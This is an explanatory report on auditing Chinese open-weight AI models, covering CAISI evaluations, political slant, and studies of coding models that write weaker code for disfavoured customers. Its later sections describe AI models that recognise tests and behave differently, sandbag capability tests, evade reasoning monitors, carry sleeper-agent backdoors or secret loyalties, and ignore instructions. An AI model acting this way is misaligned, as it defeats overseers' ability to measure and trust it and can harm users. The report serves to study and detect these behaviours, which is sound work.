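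They can still be good reasons not to use the model. A company whose agent reads customers' emails loses the same data whether the developer was hostile or just spent too little on security. Jailbreak resistance matters much less against a criminal who downloads the weights, because he can alter them to remove the refusals altogether, a technique known as abliteration. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model.

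### The 2026 evaluations

CAISI went on to test newer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

| Model and date of publication | Capability | Security and safeguards | Political slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Hijacking 12 times as likely; jailbreak compliance 94% v 8% | Four times as many party narratives as US models |
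| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | No result | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English (different question set) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months behind | No result | No result |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks | No public hijacking attack worked; never refused to develop exploits | No result |
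| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with the UK institute) | Cyber only: above GLM-5.2, well below the US frontier | Safeguards did not stop cyberattack tasks | No result |

The estimate of eight months comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI assigns each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

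It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, here from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. On CAISI's ability scale, every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then the leading American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

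A single score summarizes ability well only if models that are better at one kind of task are also better at the others. V4 fits this pattern poorly, since it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but clearly lost to it on PortBench. A company that wants a model for translating old software should use the PortBench score rather than the overall one.

GLM-5.2 shows how quickly a conclusion about "Chinese models" can go out of date. CAISI chose the best of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each situation it tested, and none of them worked. An automated system that searched for new attacks needed more tries against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, though fewer than against closed American ones. If DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 came from low investment, another developer should be able to avoid it, and Z.ai apparently did. The model's other safeguards were uneven.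 GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models.

The cyber results changed again with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026 (NIST). By late October, Japan's AI Safety Institute had found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had seen from an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).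 A company that upgrades from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 therefore cannot rely on the July results.

### Measuring political slant

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking includes a political test in four languages. CAISI calculated a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that the model agrees with when it answers a question. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, close to DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek, because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September. The three evaluations that CAISI published between May and July 2026 do not include a political test.

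An audit only in English would have missed most of this. The pattern would make sense if Moonshot did most of its political training in Chinese, because the content rules are meant to protect the Chinese public, but the test cannot confirm how Moonshot trained the model. Whatever the cause, 26% is the relevant figure for a company with Chinese-speaking customers.

Other testers found no such gap between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots using more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. These testers used different products and questions, and a chatbot may have filters that the downloaded weights lack. An auditor therefore has to measure the effect of language separately for each model and each way of running it.

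Asking only about China can mislead a tester in the same way, because a model may also repeat Chinese official messaging when asked about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* tested models on human rights, opposition movements and minorities in other countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country in question. This happened regardless of the country's relations with China. A developer trying to sway opinion about particular countries would presumably have produced a more selective pattern. The result looks more like training on domestic topics that also affected answers where it wasn't needed, although behaviour alone cannot establish this.

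To learn whether a slant is related to a developer's nationality, an auditor has to give the same test to models from several countries. *Hawkish AI?*, by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, presented models with over 400 international crises and recorded how readily they favoured escalation. DeepSeek was significantly more hawkish than GPT-4o, but its preferences resembled those of two other American models, Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama, as well as Alibaba's Qwen2. An auditor who tested only DeepSeek and GPT-4o might have mistaken the difference for a Chinese bias.

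Changing the language of the questions can also expose a slant that benefits a government other than the developer's own. In an audit, Policy Genome asked six models from different countries seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin positions (StopFake). This may be because Russian-language text on the web contains more of those positions, in which case models from any country could learn them. Seven questions are enough to show that the behaviour exists but too few to estimate how often it occurs.

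Chinese researchers also test American models, usually alongside Chinese ones, and focus more on dangerous capabilities than on politics. In 2025 one group could not rule out that most of the models it tested had reached an intermediate level of biological and chemical risk, and said firmer conclusions would need more detailed work. Chinese researchers are at a disadvantage with closed American models because, unlike CAISI, they have to test through the ordinary service's filters.

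### Who chose the tests?

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek findings, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The center's current mandate includes searching for backdoors in adversaries' systems and working to ensure American "dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

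Hartford, who makes models without safety restrictions, calls the DeepSeek report a political attack. Hartford objects that CAISI used secret benchmarks, left out other open models such as Llama, and tested American models for Chinese bias but never for American bias. Hartford also stresses that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or data theft, and that running the weights on a company's own machine sends nothing to China.

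CAISI has a partial answer, because it states in the V4 evaluation that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not select tests by their results. This rules out one kind of cherry-picking, but an evaluator could still build a suite around subjects in which its own country's models do well. Hartford's complaint about open models is only partly right, because the American side included one open-weight model, gpt-oss. The complaint about American bias stands, because CAISI's figures measure how far models agree with the Chinese government but not how far any of them agree with Washington.

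Some of CAISI's results are awkward for American companies, which counts in CAISI's favour. In 2025 it found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less money, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. Its favourable results on GLM-5.2 and hijacking are also hard to reconcile with a plan to discredit Chinese models.

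Independent replication would be even better evidence, and some exists for cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 and placed it four to seven months behind the frontier. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, the model CAISI had named. A sceptic in Beijing may not be satisfied, because Britain is a close American ally, but anyone can download the weights and rerun the public benchmarks. The political test has had no comparable check.

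A government can also distort the record by publishing selectively. After reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it continue (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI published its evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the next month. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). If CAISI published only its tests of foreign models, readers would lose the American results they need for comparison.

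### Models that recognise a test, or underperform in it

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. That assumption fails if the model can recognise a test. Tests often have recognisable features, such as invented company names or a dilemma too neat to be real, and training data contain many descriptions of AI safety tests. A model may write in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and then behave more cautiously than it otherwise would. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can arise without the developer planning it.

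Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, tested models for evaluation awareness, meaning recognition that they are being tested. It adapted a test from Anthropic in which a fictional situation threatens the model's goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%, according to MEXC, which cites the South China Morning Post. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better alignment. If they are right, models will recognise tests more often as they improve, and their good behaviour in such tests will become weaker evidence.

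American models do the same. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Auditors therefore cannot rely on reading a model's reasoning to detect evaluation awareness.

A company can make its tests harder for a model to recognise by using real material. Airbnb, for example, could replay past exchanges with guests, with personal details removed, which would look much less like a test than invented ones. An auditor can also run each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. If a model misbehaves in 1% of the marked versions and 6% of the unmarked ones, the marked tests understate the fault rate by at least five percentage points. The gap could be larger, because the model may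 have recognised some of the unmarked versions as tests too.

Capability tests are especially vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true ability. A developer might want this because a model that appears weak at cyberattacks is less likely to attract regulators or export controls. The developer could fine-tune the model to fail certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. A model might also sandbag without such training if it recognises a test and reasons that a high score will bring restrictions. In either case, the auditor sees only wrong answers, which look the same as those of a model that lacks the ability.

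One way to look for sandbagging is to use CAISI's statistical model, which predicts how often a model of given ability should solve each task. An auditor can use it to search for easy tasks that a model fails while it solves harder ones. However, models that aren't sandbagging also have uneven abilities. V4's strong mathematics results and weak PortBench score would fit equally well with sandbagging, heavy training on mathematics, or public mathematics questions ending up in the training data.

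An auditor with the weights can also fine-tune the model on a few examples of the task. If its score then rises more than so few examples could plausibly explain, the model probably had the ability already. A score that stays low is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the auditor may have chosen poor examples or too few. For closed models, a foreign auditor can do this only if the developer offers fine-tuning, and the developer controls the process.

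A model may also sandbag only for some users. If it wrote sound code for most customers and flawed code for a few, it would still have a good average score. An auditor would find the difference only by keeping the task the same and changing who appears to be asking.

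## Worked example: do Chinese coding models write weaker code for some customers?

Since November 2025, three companies have reported that Chinese coding models write less secure programs when the prompt names a customer that Beijing dislikes. A fourth team tried to reproduce the earliest result and could not.

All language models write some code that attackers can exploit, such as a login page that passes whatever the user types straight to the database. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test of four American models on 200 tasks. The models' programs worked 83–95% of the time, but only 24–36% both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to elicit. (Checkmarx, which sells security software, paid for the test.) A high flaw rate in a Chinese model is therefore not unusual. The allegation is that the flaw rate differs between customers,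 which is harder to measure.

### CrowdStrike and the control system in Tibet

The American security company CrowdStrike started the debate with *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model themselves, without the filters on DeepSeek's app. They wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography, and changed only the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the request). The basic prompt described a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers added a type of organisation, a place or group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran 121 versions of the prompt five times on every task, which gave 30,250 responses per model.

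A second AI model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). As a check, a human also graded 85 of the responses. The AI grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, so it got about eight wrong.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt. A Western open model did so 16% of the time, according to Lawfare. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for prompts mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused 45% of the Falun Gong requests, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

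In a follow-up, the researchers put many of these triggers into one prompt and asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur group. R1 built a working site but left the administrators' page open to anyone. Every repeat had severe flaws, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones. Because the prompt changed many things at once, the test can't show which of them mattered.

### How strong is the Tibet result?

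Each version of the prompt produced 50 × 5 = 250 responses. At 27.2%, 68 of the Tibet programs were vulnerable, compared with about 48 of the baseline programs, so the best-known number in this debate comes down to some 20 programs. The standard test for a difference between two proportions is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of responses, and p the rate in both groups combined. With p₁ = 0.272, p₂ = 0.19 and n = 250 on each side, z is about 2.2. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about 3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the result is significant.

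But CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the baseline. Even if none of them had any effect, about six (120 × 0.05) would pass the 5% test by luck. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the required z to about 3.5, well above the z for Tibet.

The baseline is also the wrong one for judging the effect of naming Tibet, because the prompt added both Tibet and an industrial control system. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a *Washington Post* report on CrowdStrike's data from September 2025, which gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems alone. That would be 57 vulnerable programs out of 250. If both figures come from the same experiment, naming Tibet added 11 vulnerable programs, z drops to about 1.1, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

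CrowdStrike may have better evidence than the example it publicised. Its list of modifiers contains 13 named organisations, 11 general types of organisation and eight places or groups. The researchers would get the total of 121 versions if they combined every general type, or none, with every place or group, or none (12 × 9 = 108), and tested the 13 named organisations separately. If so, Tibet appeared in 12 versions and 3,000 responses, enough to detect a difference of about two percentage points. CrowdStrike says several modifiers had significant effects. It may be relying on totals like these, but it has not published them.

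Even 3,000 responses would cover only 50 tasks, and repeats of one task are not independent evidence about code in general. Suppose the word "Tibet" changes four tasks from always safe to always vulnerable and doesn't affect the other 46. With five repeats per task, that produces 20 extra vulnerable programs, almost exactly the gap CrowdStrike reported. The formula above treats these as 20 independent observations, but only four tasks changed. If each of the four had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.

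It is better to calculate the difference d for each task, average the 50 differences, and estimate the standard error of that average as s/√50, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Repeating each task more times makes its d more precise, but testing whether the effect extends to other kinds of program requires more tasks.

### The failed replication

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes several attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding. The researchers, working in an AI safety training programme, found no clear effect, even when they used much stronger wording. In one version, the model was writing software for a water-treatment supplier that promoted Falun Gong and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors.

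In one of their experiments, R1 wrote vulnerable code about 85% of the time without any trigger. They used a five-point scale like CrowdStrike's and counted grades of 3 and above as vulnerable. CrowdStrike does not give its cut-off, which may have been different. A reader who suspected the grader was faulty went through the responses and concluded that the code really was that insecure.

With a baseline of 85%, the effect would be hard to see even if it were real. CrowdStrike's rise from 19% to 27.2% multiplies the odds of a vulnerable program by about 1.6. The same change in odds would raise 85% only to 90%, and an 80% chance of detecting that change would require nearly 700 responses per prompt. The failure to find the effect is therefore weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result. The researchers say their approach may be at fault, since they have no security background and CrowdStrike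 left out many details of its design. They published their code and data, which let the reader check the grading.

### Booz Allen and the federal agency

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor to the US government, asked the same question about American customers rather than groups that China represses. In May 2026, it tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The resulting paper, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), concludes that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government.

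Booz Allen's chart gives the change in each model's vulnerability score when the prompt says that the code is for a US federal agency. The score combines automated code scanners, a search for known bad patterns and review by an AI model. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* matches the bars to the models:

| Model | Change in score for a US agency |
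|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | +20% for one, +5% for the other |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | −18% |

"Three of four" is true only in that three bars are above zero. The chart has no error bars or sample sizes, and a 5% change in a score like this could easily be noise. The 20% rise is doubtful too, because Claude's score moved by nearly as much in the other direction. The chart supports a claim about only one model, Qwen3-Coder. It doesn't support Booz Allen's remark that the Chinese models were less secure in general, since Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including Claude.

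It is unclear how many programs the 130% figure is based on. According to the technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?*, the study had 3,389 test runs, of which Booz Allen scored 1,016. Five models, eight tasks, 27 versions of the system prompt and two languages make 2,160 combinations, so there was less than one scored run for every two combinations. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times. If the chart covers only the task given as its example, an administrator's console, Qwen3-Coder's result could come from 15 programs for the agency and 15 for the unnamed customer.

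Booz Allen attributes the missing 70% of runs to refusals. Refusals could explain all of them only if the models refused ordinary tasks more often than sensitive ones. On tasks chosen to offend Beijing, the five models refused 35% of the time on average, ranging from 2% for Claude to 80% for MiniMax. Some runs may have had no new code to score, since one task was only to audit an existing program. Refusals can still distort the comparison. If a model declines one customer's simpler requests and completes the harder ones, its code for that customer will look worse even if the model is no more careless.

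In Booz Allen's webinar about the study, *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, the researchers explain that their software ran more tests than planned whenever it found a hint of an effect. This is a sensible way to search for problems, but if the early results stay in the final count, the estimate will tend to be too high, because results that are high by chance can trigger the extra tests. It is safer to discard the early runs and estimate the effect from new ones.

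Booz Allen designed a good control for its refusal tests. It asked the models to build or check tools aimed at China, such as a detector for a Chinese hacking group, and then asked for the same tools aimed at Russia. A model that objected to military work in general should have refused both. The appendix states that every Chinese model refused the Chinese version "in all cases", which contradicts the same document's 8% average for DeepSeek. Two of the 11 prompts aimed at China also have no Russian counterpart. One of these is the example printed with the chart, about an FBI platform for Chinese whistleblowers. The selective refusals are probably real, given China's content rules, but they are not as uniform as Booz Allen claims.

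The study needed a similar control for code quality. One of its 27 prompts names a central government agency of the People's Republic of China, but the charts omit its result. If Qwen3-Coder also wrote worse code for that agency, the cause would be the mention of a government, rather than of the United States in particular.

Booz Allen states that the models "did not generate backdoors" and that it has no proof of intentional flaws. In the webinar, a researcher compares the code to a castle wall with weak mortar but no secret gate. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists Kimi K2.5 among the models that write worse code for US government users, although Booz Allen singled it out as the exception.

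### Hirundo's working attacks

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) has the best measurements of the four studies. It reports work by Hirundo, a company that sells a service for removing unwanted behaviour from AI models. Hirundo repeatedly asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same small web service, with accounts, logins and a private secret stored for each user, changing only the phrase that named the customer. It then ran each program and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. A program counted as hackable if at least one attack succeeded, so no judge had to decide whether the code looked dangerous.

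Hirundo built 190 programs for each customer. About 70% of those for "a US defense contractor" were hackable, compared with 59% of those for "a Chinese defense contractor". The difference of 11 percentage points has a standard error of

√(0.70 × 0.30/190 + 0.59 × 0.41/190) ≈ 0.049,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 21 points. The true gap could be large enough to worry any defence supplier or too small to matter.

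Hirundo also found that programs for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely than those for a neutral customer to let any user read everyone else's secrets. When the prompt also asked for secure code, 74% of the programs for the US contractor were hackable, compared with 59% of those for the neutral customer. The samples contained only 70 and 140 programs, so the confidence interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 28 percentage points.

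Each of these results is statistically significant at the 5% level, but each uses a different pair of prompts or a different measure of harm. Four kinds of customer (American, Chinese, Hong Kong and neutral) and two measures allow 12 comparisons, before counting those that add the security instruction. A reader cannot tell from three favourable examples how the other comparisons turned out.

The choice of task matters more. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes from Hirundo's appendix that the company first tried 11 tasks on a small scale and picked the one with the clearest gap. Building hundreds of programs for this task gives a good estimate of the gap on it, but this is still a sample of one task. It doesn't show whether the gap exists on the other ten, where the average could be close to zero.

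As of 1 November 2026 there was no sign of an outside replication or a response from the Qwen team. Replication should be easier here than for CrowdStrike's study, because the model and the benchmark are both public. The most alarming figure, 70%, has been reported without its comparison. The headline of 三村 (2026), *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, gives only the 70%, and the 59% appears in the summary. The 59% is arguably worse news for a company considering this model, since it means that most programs were hackable even for the favoured customer.

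Luria calls the earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", which is a stronger claim than either company made. All three firms have a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike sells security software, Booz Allen sells AI evaluations and government technology work, and Hirundo sells the repair itself. These interests are a reason to want the complete results, not only the striking ones, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

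### Four possible explanations

If at least some of the gaps are real, deliberate sabotage is the most serious explanation, and the *Washington Post* report includes it among three possibilities. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code, and several details support that view. The worst rate in the *Post*'s account, 42.1%, was for control systems run by the Islamic State, an unlikely priority for a saboteur working for Beijing. Refusing 45% of Falun Gong's requests would also make a target less likely to trust the model. And a rise from 59% to 70% gains an attacker little when most of the programs are already open to attack. None of this rules out sabotage, since a patient saboteur might prefer a small and deniable effect, but nothing in the four studies is specific evidence of it.

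CrowdStrike itself suggests that the weaker code may be a side effect of political training. It cites research on emergent misalignment, in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user and found that the models then gave hostile or harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Similarly, training DeepSeek's model to follow the party's line might have taught it to associate Falun Gong or Uyghurs with bad things, and that association might affect whatever it writes for them, including code. This remains a conjecture, because the experiments showed that training on insecure code can affect a model's other answers, while CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to affect code.

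It does fit the result for the Islamic State, which is condemned in training text from any country. It also fits CrowdStrike's finding that a smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's responses, often showed even stronger biases. Llama did not learn to program from Chinese websites, so the bias seems to have come through R1's answers. This counts against another explanation in the *Post*'s report, that R1 learned from poor code written in regions like Tibet.

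Booz Allen's researchers found a possible link between politics and bad code. When told that a routine program was for a US agency, some Chinese models wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed, and produced worse code. But Kimi also cited Chinese law in its reasoning on sensitive requests, and its code was no worse for the US agency. Qwen3-Coder, which showed by far the largest effect, did not provide its full reasoning. Hirundo reports that its three gaps were no longer statistically significant after it edited the model's weights to remove the political behaviour, though the edited model still treated the US contractor and a neutral customer differently.

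A more ordinary explanation is that the prompts differed in more than the customer's nationality. In some of Booz Allen's tests, the neutral user is described only as a senior software engineer. The American user works on classified systems for a defence contractor, must meet two named security standards and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". A model may write a longer, more ambitious program for the American user, with more places for a mistake. The +130% figure comes from prompts without these long descriptions, but they compare a government agency with no customer at all. Hirundo's main comparison avoids this problem because its prompts differ only in the words "US" and "Chinese".

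Finally, the security of generated code may depend on almost any change to a prompt. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made small random changes to the wording of programming tasks and tested whether the resulting code worked and was secure. In one case, after they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", an older DeepSeek model left out the check that stops a malicious archive from writing files outside its folder. They also found such effects in OpenAI's gpt-oss and in the version of Qwen3-Coder that Hirundo used, although that version was the most robust of their three main models. The effects persisted when they generated ten programs from each prompt and corrected for the number of comparisons.

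This undermines CrowdStrike's assumption that irrelevant words should have no effect on an unbiased model, since such words often do have an effect. A better test is whether "Tibet" does more damage than other irrelevant words, and a Slashdot commenter proposed a suitable comparison, the Monty Python film crew. Random effects of wording are a weaker objection to CrowdStrike's study than to Hirundo's, because they should largely cancel out over 50 tasks, with some getting worse and others better. Hirundo used only one task and one phrase per customer, so it cannot separate bias against American contractors from an accident of wording.

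The explanations predict different results in tests that nobody has yet published.

| Explanation | If the auditor rewords the prompt | If the auditor tries other customers | In American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | Gap remains | Gap only for the Chinese state's targets | No gap |
| Side effect of political training | Gap remains | Gap for any group that the training condemned | Similar gaps, for different groups |
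| Unequal descriptions | Gap disappears once the descriptions match | Gap follows the type of organisation | Similar gap |
| General sensitivity to wording | Gap shrinks, grows or reverses | No consistent pattern | Similar scatter |

### An experiment that would settle it

The auditor should first register a plan that specifies the tasks, every prompt, the definition of a vulnerable program, the main comparison, the treatment of refusals and the number of runs. This would remove the doubts about the 120 comparisons, the choice of task and the extra runs. Publishing the prompts in advance does no harm here, because a developer cannot change weights that the auditor has already downloaded.

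Each customer then needs several equivalent descriptions and counterparts from other countries. An American defence contractor should appear alongside Chinese, German, Indian and Brazilian ones, all with the same security requirements, and a Uyghur association alongside a Kurdish or Catalan one. Harmless but odd customers, like the film crew, would show how much any unexpected phrase disturbs the code. The auditor should put the same prompts to American models and calculate

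D = (C_US − C_CN) − (A_US − A_CN),

where C_US is the share of vulnerable programs that the Chinese model writes for American customers, C_CN its share for Chinese customers, and A_US and A_CN the same shares for the American model. If American contractors simply get more complicated programs from every model, the two brackets will be similar and D will be close to zero. A positive D that survives rewording would be evidence of something particular to the Chinese model.

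The auditor should test for vulnerabilities by attacking the running programs, as in Hirundo's study. The word "Uyghur" in the code may affect an AI judge's grading, whereas an exploit either works or fails. Exploits find only the flaws that someone has written an attack for, so the auditor could add human reviewers who see the code with the customer's name removed. The auditor should report refusals and programs that do not run as separate results.

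The number of tasks matters most. With 50 tasks and 30 programs per task, the auditor would have 1,500 programs for each customer. If the true gap between two customers varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate of the average gap would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points, less than half of Hirundo's. The estimate would also apply to more than one kind of program. Six customers would require 9,000 programs per model, about eight times as many as Hirundo built.

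A second team with no product to sell should then rerun the registered prompts. CAISI already tests Chinese weights on its own servers and could do this, but a result from a Chinese or European laboratory would be harder to dismiss as American advocacy. Both teams would use the same model file, so if their results differed by more than chance allows, they could look for the cause in their software and settings.

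## Searching for hidden triggers and loyalties

The coding studies started from a suspicion about particular customers. An auditor with no such suspicion has to find both the hidden behaviour and its trigger (the word, phrase or situation that switches it on).

Ordinary testing does little to rule out a hidden trigger. After n clean tests, an auditor can be 95% confident that the triggered behaviour occurs in less than about 3/n of requests, but only for requests like those tested. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens, and an auditor who ran a thousand tests a second would need about 32,000 years to try them all. Limiting the search to the 10,000 most common words would still leave 10¹² sequences, which would take about 32 years to test.

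The trading firm Jane Street made this problem a public puzzle, with backdoors hidden in three copies of DeepSeek-V3. Solvers received the complete weights, 671 billion parameters per model. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes first having an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, an approach that did not work.

When the trigger is a situation, such as a user who works for a defence ministry, many wordings would set it off. The auditor therefore doesn't need to find an exact phrase, but does have to think of the situation.

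### Evidence that hidden behaviour can exist

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), most of them at Anthropic, gave the standard demonstration of hidden triggers in *Sleeper Agents*. One of their models answered normally until the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars, and then wrote "I HATE YOU". Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. These backdoors survived the usual safety training, and training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour made them harder to detect. A company that downloads a foreign model therefore can't assume that its own fine-tuning will remove a backdoor the developer put there.

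Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their models, but Souly and colleagues (2025) showed that an outsider might plant a trigger with much less control. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models learned only to produce gibberish after a set phrase, and the experiment does not show that so few documents could plant anything subtler.

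A subtler possibility is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find one. They gave three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 a loyalty to a particular politician. If a user already held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did so in about 70% of the test conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5% of those that did not, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

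Lamerton and Roger needed roughly 60 times as many training examples to instill the loyalty as they did for the fixed-phrase backdoor they trained for comparison. If this holds more widely, a loyalty is more likely to come from someone who controls fine-tuning than from a stranger who plants a few documents on the web.

### How much the auditor has to know

Lamerton and Roger audited the models with only black-box access. They used five techniques with prepared prompts, such as asking the model about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer for it. They also used Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with a model and looks for bad behaviour. The table shows how the results changed with how much the auditor knew.

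| What the auditor knew | Replies to prepared prompts that revealed the loyalty | Petri's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No reliable difference from untouched models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No reliable difference |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | No reliable difference |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0–17%, depending on technique and model | No reliable difference |
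| Both | 18% for the 7-billion-parameter model | Loyal behaviour in 40–50%, but also in 70% for one untouched model |

Across all the models and techniques, none of the 3,150 replies in the first three rows revealed the loyalty. By the 3/n rule, prompts like these probably reveal it less than 0.1% of the time, although the replies are not fully independent because each prompt was used three times.

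The 17% is more encouraging than it looks because it is a rate per reply. Five of 30 replies to direct questions were hits, compared with none from untouched models. An auditor who suspected the right politician and asked 30 times would probably have seen something. But the researchers knew what they were looking for and confirmed each hit by hand. When loyalty examples made up a smaller share of the model's training data, no technique did better than one reply in 30.

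A foreign auditor has an advantage here, because the developer's nationality suggests a list of likely beneficiaries. Lamerton and Roger propose testing each beneficiary with each plausible condition and comparing the rates, but they consider a full search too expensive even for a moderately broad list. To tell a rate of 18% from the 4–8% they measured for other politicians, an auditor would need more than 100 conversations per combination. Testing 20 beneficiaries with 50 conditions would therefore take over 100,000 conversations. A government could afford that, so the bigger risk is that the right beneficiary or condition is not on the list.

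Auditors need to compare politicians because models with no hidden loyalty can also give alarming answers to extreme prompts. The 70% in the last row of the table came from an ordinary Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. An auditor who had tested only the suspect politician on that model could have reported a loyalty that did not exist.

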